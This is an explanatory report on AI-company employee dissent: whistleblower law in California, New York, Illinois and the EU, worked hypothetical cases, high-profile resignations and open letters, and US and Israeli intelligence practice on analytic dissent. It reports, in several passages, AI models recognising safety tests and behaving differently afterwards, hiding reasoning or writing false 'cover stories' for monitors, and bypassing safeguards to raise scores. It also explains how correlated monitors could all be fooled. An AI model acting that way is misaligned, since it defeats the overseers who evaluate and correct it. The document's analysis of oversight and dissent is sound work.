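A different federal bill could weaken the state protections. In June, two members of the House released a draft that would override, for three years, state laws on how companies develop AI. The draft also included protections for whistleblowers, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The sponsors have since split it into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one sponsor's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". If Congress overrode SB 53 without a strong replacement for its whistleblower section, employees could have less protection than they do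 now.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. Unlike SB 53, it has no whistleblower section. Employees in New York can rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Section 740 also covers former employees and many independent contractors, and it applies regardless of a person's role.

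For many dissenters, this ordinary employment law is better than California's specialised one. A contractor who thinks a model's safeguards are dangerously weak could use it without showing that the danger would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The main drawback is that she normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger.

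Illinois also has a general Whistleblower Act, which since 2025 has covered good-faith reports of substantial and specific dangers as well as of violations of law. The annual outside audit under the state's AI law, SB 315, gives staff another chance to expose a skipped test or a broken commitment.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in the areas it covers. Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has extended the Directive to breaches of that Act. The Directive protects employees, former staff, contractors, job applicants and shareholders. Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and the protection also covers reports of breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to.

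The EU Whistleblower Directive requires that a report concern a breach of law, but the AI Act makes this condition easier to meet than it would be in the United States. Under the Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose a systemic risk must evaluate those models and assess and reduce the risk. An employee who thinks an evaluation was badly inadequate can therefore argue that the company broke a legal duty. A company that made a reasonable judgement she disagrees with has probably not broken the law, and the line between a poor assessment and an illegal one is still uncertain.

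Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months, explaining what they did or plan to do and why. This feedback is much closer to a reasoned answer than California's monthly updates are. If the company punishes the reporter, she has to show only that she made a protected report and suffered harm. The law presumes the company retaliated unless it proves it had other, justified reasons.

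An employee can also report directly to the authorities. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can use it anonymously, and the office can send them questions without learning who they are. Someone in San Francisco can use it too, but the Directive might not protect her from an American employer. It works through the national laws of EU countries, and a California court would not necessarily apply those laws to her contract.

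The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is unusual because it deals with disagreement that involves no violation. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture. Examples include letting staff challenge decisions about systemic risk, giving risk assessors enough independence and suitable incentives, and using anonymous surveys to find out whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns. Another is not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks.

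OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, and Meta has refused. The Code gives employees no right to sue, and the examples are only indicators, so a company could omit one and still argue that its culture was healthy. But the AI Office can ask a signatory how it meets the commitment. A company would have difficulty answering convincingly if its own survey showed that half of its safety staff were afraid to object.

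### How the rules apply to three employees

The following employees are invented. All three work in California for a large developer, and their jobs make them responsible for managing catastrophic risk.

| | Is she protected if she tells her manager? | If she tells the attorney general or a federal agency? | If she tells METR or a journalist? | What is most uncertain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biologist thinks a weapons test understates a model's ability | Probably | Probably | Not by SB 53 | Whether the error creates a specific and substantial danger |
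| An engineer knows the company never ran a test that its system card describes | Yes, if the test was important | Yes, if the test was important | Not by SB 53 | Whether the false statement was material |
| An analyst accepts the risk estimate but thinks the release was reckless | Probably | Probably | Not by SB 53 | Whether the harm fits the definition of catastrophic risk |

A model scores 40% on a test of knowledge about biological weapons, below the 60% at which its developer would add stronger safeguards. A biologist thinks the model would score 70% with better tools. The developer plans to release it in two weeks.

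SB 53 probably protects an employee who explains that releasing a model could give amateurs expert-level help with a weapon. If she writes only that the model's score should be 70%, the company could argue that she was making a technical criticism rather than reporting a danger. Her case would be weaker still if the company planned to apply stronger safeguards anyway, or if the model was only repeating textbook material.

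She also has to be careful with documents. If she sends the attorney general confidential test results, the federal immunity for trade secrets may not apply, because she suspects a danger rather than a violation of law. SB 53 would still stop the company from enforcing a contract that prevents her report, and she could argue that a trade-secret lawsuit was retaliation, but it is unclear whether a court would agree. She would be safer if she also had reason to believe the company had broken its own framework, for example by ignoring a promise to test the model with the best available tools.

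A colleague who thinks the same test overstates the model's ability has less legal protection. He isn't reporting a danger, so that part of SB 53 doesn't help him. He could use the ban on misleading statements if the company knowingly published an inflated estimate of catastrophic risk, but an honest overestimate would probably fall under the good-faith exception. American law therefore protects people who think an assessment is too reassuring much more than people who think it is too alarming.

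A company's system card describes a test of whether the model can escape human control. The engineer who maintains the records knows that nobody ran the test.

The engineer has the strongest case of the three, because she can point to a fact that the company misstated. SB 53 lets companies publish the required risk assessments in a system card, so a false description of an important test may be illegal. If the card's writers honestly thought that a colleague had run the test, the good-faith exception might excuse the company. The engineer would still be protected, because she had reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

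She would keep much of this protection even if her job had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, because section 1102.5 covers all employees who report suspected violations. She can also give the records to a lawyer or a government official in confidence under the trade-secret immunity. If investors relied on the false claim, she could go to the SEC and might receive an award. Her case would be weakest if the missing test were trivial. If it measured how well the model wrote poetry, for example, the false description would have little to do with catastrophic risk, and SB 53 would probably not apply.

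An AI company estimates a 10% chance that its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and an analyst there thinks the estimate is right. Executives release the model with weak safeguards because a rival is about to launch something similar.

SB 53 may protect the employee even though the company measured the risk correctly and its framework lets the executives decide, because the law does not require a mistake or a broken rule. The company's own estimate is good evidence that her fear is reasonable. The executives could reply that the rival's model would create the same danger anyway, so theirs does not "materially contribute" to it. It is uncertain how a court would treat that argument. Arguing that the benefits justify the risk would not remove her protection, which depends on whether she reasonably believed there was a danger.

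If her estimate is instead a 10% chance that criminals will use the model to defraud thousands of pensioners of a few hundred dollars each, she is unlikely to have a claim under SB 53, because the criminals are directing the model and no single incident would cause losses near $1 billion. Under New York's general law, she would have to persuade a court that financial harm is a danger to public health or safety. The federal bill might help her, but it uses similar language and Congress has not passed it.

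SB 53 would not protect any of the three if she went to a newspaper, even if everything she said was true. In an EU country, the Directive would protect her for going public if she had reported a suspected breach to the authorities and they had taken no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases). It would also protect her for going public immediately if she reasonably believed that the breach might cause an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. The engineer could probably meet these conditions most easily, because she would have the least difficulty identifying a breach.

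## Resignations, open letters and collective pressure

American law gives little protection to an employee who tells the public that a lawful release is reckless. Some staff speak out anyway, usually after resigning or together with hundreds of colleagues. Some of them hope to change their employer's mind, while others think no company will slow down alone, so they address governments and the public instead.

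### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

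Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In an interview the next day, Coxon said that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had added to his worries. He described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until "it kind of snapped".

Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of what he had written. Evan Hubinger, who had co-written Anthropic's internal review of its 2025 risk assessment, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards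 better behavior". Outside Anthropic, Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.

Hubinger's figure is compatible with Anthropic's August report, which rated the risk from misalignment as "low". The report covered Anthropic's own current models, while Hubinger was talking about AI in general over ten years, including systems that nobody has built yet. The disagreement that Coxon made public was mostly about where AI development is heading, and much less about whether Anthropic had misjudged a particular model.

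Neither company immediately answered Huamani's requests for comment. Anthropic had recently said it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. On September 12, four days after Coxon's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI capabilities to improve more slowly.

### David Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, less than a month later, had more to do with how the company assesses its models. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve frontier launches, according to *The Indian Express*. *The Atlantic* published his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", on October 3, two days after OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three other safety staff.

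Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. There is a serious argument for this practice, since testers cannot anticipate everything that millions of people will try, and releasing a fairly weak model can reveal problems while they are still small. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that Robinson acknowledged OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". But he thought the time for this approach was over, because an error with a much more capable model could be disastrous. He also warned that a model may recognise a safety test, behave well during it and act differently once people are using it. The company might then discover the problem only through an accident.

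A former OpenAI employee wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes his call for "layers of redundancy", so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, and fail independently, a dangerous action will get past all three only once in a million attempts. But extra layers help much less when they share a weakness. If all three rely on reading the model's written reasoning, a model that hides its intentions might get past them together, and the combined failure rate could be close to one in 100.

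AI developers cannot rely on learning from accidents as other industries did, and Robinson's proposals partly account for this. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wanted AI companies to draw more on safety expertise from other fields. He also wanted new science before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. Under his proposals, researchers would need to show that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

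OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. It also said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and real-time monitoring. The August pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra support the claim that it sometimes holds back. Robinson might answer that a company that moves fast and stops when it finds a problem is still learning by trial and error. But OpenAI delayed Astra because of test results, before any customer had used it.

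### New facts and general warnings

Few people were better placed than Robinson to know whether a system card had misreported a test. Mint, Engadget and The Indian Express report that his essay criticized OpenAI's culture and pace, but they don't mention any claim that a particular safety report was wrong. If he had revealed that testers stopped an evaluation too early, outsiders would know which estimate to question. A warning that the company is moving too fast gives them reason to trust all its assessments somewhat less, but they can't tell from it how much less.

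In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril". He did not specify why he was leaving (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*).

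General warnings from former employees still have some value. These employees knew far more about their companies than outsiders do, and they gave up well-paid jobs. They may also have had details they couldn't share, since publishing confidential test results risks a lawsuit. But readers may not be able to tell from a general warning whether the employee had damning evidence or only a strong feeling of unease.

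### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, he and more than a thousand other employees of AI companies signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the attack on Hugging Face. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They were particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, possibly faster than people can understand or control them.

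The AI workers wanted companies to be able to slow down later, with a third party checking that every company was doing so. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved an unofficial copy of the signatory list on the day of publication.

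| Employer | Signatories on July 28 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |
| Total | 1,134 | 100% |

By September the total had passed 1,300. These numbers do not measure how worried each company's staff are, because the companies differ greatly in size and most of Google's employees do not work on advanced AI. Almost a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, withheld their names.

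The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter had only thirteen signatories, none of whom ran an AI company. The later letter discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* was signed by Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, its head of safety Saachi Jain, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, among others. Anthropic formally supported this letter, and OpenAI appears to have done so too in a statement, quoted by Mowshowitz, about contributing to government-led work.

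It is debatable whether the letter was dissent, because some of its signatories make the decisions that dissenters object to, and they were asking the government to solve a problem their companies already said they had. The moderate wording probably helped attract so many signatures, but it also allowed executives to sign without committing to change anything.

People who thought a slowdown might be useful one day signed the same sentence about "pacing" as people who thought it was already overdue. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* lists four researchers who left their jobs after Coxon did: Robert O'Callahan, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind, and Joe Benton of Anthropic. The first three are on the July list, as are Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch.

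### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

After Coxon resigned, some employees urged their executives to pause development, according to six people cited in an article republished by The Irish Times. On September 10, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a more organised effort, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people considering quitting to also think about "how to use your leverage in staying".

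Employees who refuse work together have leverage because they are hard to replace. Suppose ten engineers understand the software that a large training run depends on. If one refuses to work on the run, the others can cover for her, but if eight refuse, the company may have to postpone it. The engineers also keep their access to information and can return to work once the company meets their demands, whereas people who have resigned have little left to offer or withhold.

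Acting together requires the eight to agree on a demand, and some might want a two-week delay while others want a permanent stop. They could more easily agree to demand that the company keep a promise, but many safety frameworks contain few firm ones. American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it is doubtful whether this covers a demand to delay a model. There is no public evidence so far that the coalition has won a concession from any company.

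### The November report on unreleased models

On November 24, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Mills had more than two dozen sources, who disagreed about whether researchers could fix the problems.

These sources made more specific claims than Coxon or Robinson had. They said the models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had concealed their reasoning or written a false "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Reinforcement learning may be one cause, since a model rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat, and may bypass a safeguard if doing so raises its score.

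If the claims about false reasoning are right, they weaken the case for monitoring models through their written reasoning. An outside evaluator with access to the test records could check the claims. METR's team at Anthropic might be able to do this because it has access to internal systems.

It is harder to judge how widely staff share these fears. Mills did not name the sources or say how many came from each company, and some of the people who described the debate worked elsewhere. Two dozen people is also few compared with the 533 Anthropic employees who signed the July letter. A model's absence from the market does not show that anyone considered it too dangerous to sell. Anthropic told Axios in August that its Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it had never intended to release.

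Both companies told Mills that safety work might slow them down, and neither disputed that many staff had doubts. Anthropic's spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Anthropic had already delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. Some employees had also told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. The delay at Anthropic is some evidence against that, though nobody outside the company knows how long it lasted or what it cost.

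### Did staff pressure change anything?

The companies made several changes in the months after the Hugging Face attack, but the staff who had been asking for more caution may not have been the reason.

| When | What changed | The company's stated reason | What links it to staff pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI delayed Astra, paused some training and began rewriting its safety framework | Possible Critical capability, and signs of misalignment in unreleased models | An unnamed source described concern among researchers |
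| September | Amodei called for slower progress, and both companies promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's | The need for more caution across the industry | Timing, and Altman's remarks at a staff meeting |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Timing only |
| By November 24 | OpenAI adopted new safety requirements, and Anthropic delayed some pre-training | Safety at OpenAI, security at Anthropic | The companies mentioned them when a reporter asked about staff fears |

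The best evidence of internal pressure is from August. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that the Hugging Face attack had started a broader change in how the companies thought about developing AI safely, and that researchers had "a lot of real concern internally". Altman instead emphasized the behavior of unreleased models, telling the journalist Alex Heath that they were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The two explanations are compatible. The attack alarmed staff and executives at the same time, so the executives might have paused training even if no employee had raised concerns. Showing that pressure caused the pause would require evidence such as a message in which an executive changed a plan because of staff objections.

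Coxon's resignation cannot explain everything that happened in September. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki had called for restraint two days earlier, on September 6. Amodei had signed the July letter, so his essay developed a position he already held, although the public reaction to Coxon may have influenced its timing or tone. In the same week, Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Their worries are more likely to have had some influence on what he said because he was speaking to them directly.

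But the condition "alongside its rivals" is hard to meet. Two people told The New York Times that the companies feared agreeing to slow down together might break competition law. OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on August 28, a month after the letter, and there is no sign that Coxon's resignation interrupted the training.

Politicians have been more open about the influence of these warnings. Representative Ro Khanna called the outpouring in September a "wake-up call" and proposed a new agency to regulate AI. After the November report, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The article also mentions that Anthropic's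 shares fell below their initial offering price that morning, but nobody has shown that the report caused the fall.

### What a resignation costs

Coxon can no longer comment on Anthropic's draft risk reports, and Robinson cannot insist on a caveat in OpenAI's next system card. Someone who resigns gives up a little influence over many decisions and gets a lot of attention, which may last only a week. Some people regain influence elsewhere. Leike, for example, joined Anthropic and signed the 2026 letter as one of its employees. His warnings may have helped him there, but he could no longer raise them with OpenAI's leaders through that company's review process.

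Resignations can also make a company's later assessments look more reassuring. If the most worried members of a safety team leave in protest, the team's average estimate of the danger falls even though the model has not changed. A company that relies on staff surveys, as Anthropic has, would then have weaker grounds for caution. It could reduce this problem by asking departing employees for a final estimate and reporting their answers alongside the survey.

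The public hears mostly from people with strong opinions. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and the executives' signatures on the July letter fit this, but he cited no survey. Concern about extinction extends beyond people who resign. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10%, close to Hubinger's, when the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI.

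Named employees who publicly reject the alarm are much harder to find. Pachocki disputed some of the criticism of Astra's hidden reasoning, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI opposed part of the "Right to Warn" letter, but both signed "Pacing the Frontier". Executives at both companies have come closest to making an opposing case, arguing that more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. OpenAI's results on this are mixed. Astra behaved better than its predecessor in one test, but GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than Astra.

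An employee who thinks the danger is exaggerated has little to gain by saying so under her own name, especially when her chief executive and many of her colleagues have just signed a letter about it. But employees who didn't sign aren't necessarily sceptics. Some may have thought the letter too weak, distrusted the government, worried about their careers or never seen it. An anonymous survey of all technical staff, run by an outside evaluator, would reach these people too.

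## How intelligence agencies handle analytic dissent

Intelligence agencies have argued over uncertain dangers for much longer than AI companies and have detailed rules for handling those arguments. Intelligence analysts use secret reports, satellite images and public information to judge what another country is doing or may do next. Analytic dissent is a recorded disagreement with such a judgement. The 18 US intelligence agencies often disagree, and official inquiries have made some of their worst mistakes public.

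### Keeping analysis apart from policy

American intelligence agencies do not recommend policies. An analyst may estimate that a foreign government has a 70% chance of falling within a year, but the president and other officials decide whether to support that government. This separation is meant to stop people who want a particular policy from choosing the facts that justify it.

Analysis can become useless if analysts are too separate from policymakers. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) describes a disagreement over this separation that has lasted more than 70 years. Sherman Kent, who founded modern American intelligence analysis, wanted analysts to keep their distance from policymakers to stay objective. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, warned that nobody would read analysis that ignored the questions policymakers were facing.

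Policymakers can also properly ask analysts to reconsider a judgement, for example when new evidence arrives. The request becomes improper when it comes with pressure for a particular answer. CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* lists subtle forms of pressure, such as mocking an analyst for missing something "obvious" or leaving her out of a meeting about changes to her work.

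### Directive 203

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the agencies and sets common rules for their analysis, mainly in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts must be objective and independent of political considerations, use all available sources, and finish in time for someone to act on their work. They must also follow nine rules of "tradecraft", or analytic method, several of which make disagreements easier to see.

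One rule from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets fixed meanings for words that express likelihood. Analysts can use either of two sets of terms, but ODNI strongly encourages them not to mix the two.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
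| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Fixed probability terms make it harder for analysts to argue over wording when they agree about the danger, but the terms cover wide ranges. An analyst who puts the chance of a coup at 57% and one who puts it at 79% can both write "likely", and readers won't know how far apart the estimates are.

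Analysts state the likelihood of an event separately from their confidence in the judgement, which depends on how good the evidence and reasoning behind it are. An analyst might write that a missile test next month is likely, and then add that she has low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one informant. The directive forbids her to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse them. A colleague may agree that a test is likely but think the informant deserves more trust, or may trust the informant and still think a test is unlikely.

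Analysts must also distinguish between information, assumptions and judgements. Suppose satellite images show trucks entering a military base. An analyst assumes that the trucks are carrying missiles, as they did last year, and judges that the unit is preparing to fire. A colleague who thinks the trucks are carrying food can challenge the assumption without disputing the images. If the argument depends on the assumption, the analyst has to state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong.

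Directive 203 tells analysts to consider other plausible explanations, particularly when they are very uncertain or when an improbable event could do great harm. It also tells them not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so they should not hide a dispute behind vague wording that everyone can accept. When agencies differ significantly, they must consider the difference fully and bring it to their readers' attention. Curlee credits the directive with the practice of footnoting alternative views, but the directive does not specify where a dissent should appear or how much space it should get.

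### The analytic ombuds

An analyst who thinks someone has distorted an assessment can go to an ombuds, an official who handles complaints informally and confidentially. She normally has to use her own agency's procedure first, but she can go to the ombuds at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence if that fails or if she doubts her agency will keep her complaint confidential.

The ombuds can advise an analyst, arbitrate, make recommendations and open an inquiry into bias or political pressure. The directive gives the ombuds no power to rewrite an assessment or overrule the head of an agency. An analyst who honestly disagrees with an assessment about missiles may therefore get a fair hearing, but the conclusion may stay the same.

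The ombuds holds no other job at ODNI, which should make it easier to stay neutral. But the ombuds reports to one of the director's deputies, which is a weakness if the pressure comes from the director's office. Curlee, a former CIA analyst, calls the arrangement "a complaint box held by the perpetrator". She wants Congress to give the ombuds a direct line to its intelligence committees and the same protection against removal as an inspector general.

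In addition to taking complaints, ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished reports and surveys thousands of analysts and managers in confidence every year. It must report the results to Congress.

### How a dissent enters an estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is the agencies' most authoritative joint assessment. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts within ODNI, manages its production. One of the council's officers oversees the drafting, and agency representatives go through the text together and try to agree on the wording. The agency heads then review the result.

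An agency that cannot accept a judgement can put its view into the estimate under its own name. Dissents used to appear mostly in footnotes, and intelligence officers still speak of "taking a footnote", but a dissent can also go in the main text or in a box. CSIS says dissents are fairly common, and the agencies have encouraged them more since the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq.

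Knowing which agency dissented helps readers judge how much weight to give the dissent. For example, readers may give more weight to the Energy Department's dissent about nuclear equipment because the department employs many of the government's nuclear experts. It can also alert readers to a bias. According to CSIS, agencies tend to overvalue the intelligence they collect themselves, so the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, tends to dissent when it thinks the intercepts contradict the majority view.

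The right to dissent from an intelligence estimate belongs to agencies, so an analyst who disagrees with her own agency may have no way to get her view into the estimate. In 1967 the CIA analyst Samuel Adams argued that the American military was counting far too few enemy fighters in Vietnam. General William Westmoreland's command wanted lower numbers that would show progress, and the CIA's leaders eventually accepted a compromise. Because the CIA had agreed to the estimate, Adams could not record his disagreement in a footnote. The scale of the Tet Offensive a few months later suggested that he had been right.

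### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

The best-known recorded dissents concern Iraq's supposed nuclear weapons programme. In September 2002, while the United States was debating whether to go to war, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a later Senate inquiry, explains that the agencies had never written one on the subject. They finished the estimate within a few weeks, on October 1.

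Much of the nuclear argument was about aluminium tubes. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of them, and Jordan had intercepted a shipment in 2001. The CIA and most other agencies thought Iraq wanted them as rotors for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to produce material for a bomb. Energy Department experts thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and matched the dimensions of an artillery rocket Iraq already made.

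The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) relied heavily on the Energy Department's experts and also thought the tubes were probably for rockets. But the two departments disagreed about the nuclear programme as a whole.

| | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Had Iraq restarted its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and most other agencies | Probably | Yes |
| Energy Department | Probably not | Yes |
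| INR | Probably not | The evidence was inadequate |

The Energy Department thought other evidence showed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) accepted that Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons, but did not think Iraq's known activities amounted to a serious effort to build them.

Both dissents were easy to find in the classified estimate. The Energy Department's was in brackets next to the majority's judgement about the tubes. INR's appeared in a box in the body of the text and in another at the end of the key judgements, the summary that busy officials were most likely to read. The summary's first paragraph directed readers to INR's view.

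INR's objection about uranium was much harder to find. INR considered reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa highly dubious, but it said so at the end of its passage on the tubes, about 60 pages after the estimate's discussion of uranium. An official who read only the uranium section would have missed the dissent.

### What the public version left out

On October 4, a few days before Congress voted to authorise the war, the CIA published an unclassified version of the estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank, compared it with the classified text. The public version left out the dissents of the Energy Department, INR and the Air Force, often replacing them with phrases such as "most analysts assess". It also removed signs of uncertainty. In the classified estimate, the agencies wrote "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of several chemical weapons. The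 public version dropped "We assess that", so the claim read like an established fact.

The White House released parts of the classified estimate in July 2003, after the invasion. The Australian Parliament later reprinted those parts in its own inquiry, marking the words that the public version had omitted.

The public version acknowledged that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but ordinary readers could not tell that these specialists included the government's leading centrifuge experts. Readers might reasonably have assumed that a few analysts had been outvoted by people who knew more about the question, when the opposite was closer to the truth.

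After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme and that the tubes were most likely for rockets. INR had been right on both points, but it had not dissented from the majority's mistaken claim that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons.

### Recording a dissent does not make anyone heed it

President George W. Bush was told about the disagreement. The National Journal (2006) reported that he received a one-page summary of the estimate in early October 2002, and that it included the view of the Energy Department and INR that the tubes were for conventional weapons. *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence* (2004), a New York Times investigation, quotes George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, as saying that "alternative views were shared" with the administration. Tenet also said he had made clear that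 the nuclear case was weaker than the case on chemical and biological weapons.

The administration continued to use the tubes as evidence. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges. He acknowledged that other experts disagreed, but did not mention that his own department's intelligence bureau was among the dissenters.

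Rejecting a dissent can be reasonable. A White House spokesman told The New York Times that the agencies sometimes have to make "tough assessments about competing interpretations of facts". When most agencies take one view and two disagree, a president without technical training has good reason to start with the majority. But the president could also have asked which agencies understood centrifuges, or had the Energy Department and CIA experts argue in front of him. The written dissent gave him the chance to do either but did not require it.

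Members of Congress could also read the classified estimate, including its dissents, before they voted, but few are thought to have done so. They voted within two weeks, which left little time to study a long technical document, and they could not discuss its secret contents with voters or most outside experts. The dissents were useful afterwards because they proved that the mistake had been avoidable and showed who had seen the problem.

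### Assigned opposition

Recording dissent helps only if somebody disagrees, and sometimes nearly everyone makes the same mistake. A few organisations have therefore assigned people to argue against the prevailing view.

Israel adopted this method after Egypt and Syria surprised it in October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. Analysts then explained away the troops gathering near the Suez Canal as an exercise. A young intelligence officer, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote in the days before the war that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass the warning on.

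The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, criticised the country's dependence on a single military estimate and recommended that other bodies, including the foreign ministry, be able to analyse intelligence themselves. Military intelligence also set up a small review unit whose Aramaic name roughly means "the opposite is likely". Its officers act as devil's advocates, looking for weak points in the main assessment and writing papers that argue for a different conclusion. They can send these directly to senior decision-makers, so an analyst's manager cannot block them as Siman-Tov's superior blocked him.

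Unlike ordinary dissenters, devil's advocates can't be punished for disagreeing, because that is their job. But colleagues can dismiss what they write for the same reason. If a unit challenges all of 50 assessments and five turn out to be wrong, a commander can't identify those five from the fact that they were challenged, so he has to read the arguments. The Israeli unit still existed when Hamas launched its surprise attack in October 2023, so having such a unit does not guarantee that the majority will change its mind.

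American agencies had also judged war unlikely in 1973, although they had seen much of the Arab build-up. INR had warned in May that war by autumn would become more likely than not if diplomacy stayed stalled, but it was less worried by the time war began. An official post-mortem that December found that the agencies had collected plenty of evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The agencies began sending policymakers alert memoranda, short warnings that a crisis might be close. These would speed up warnings, but only after analysts had recognised the danger.

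### Team B

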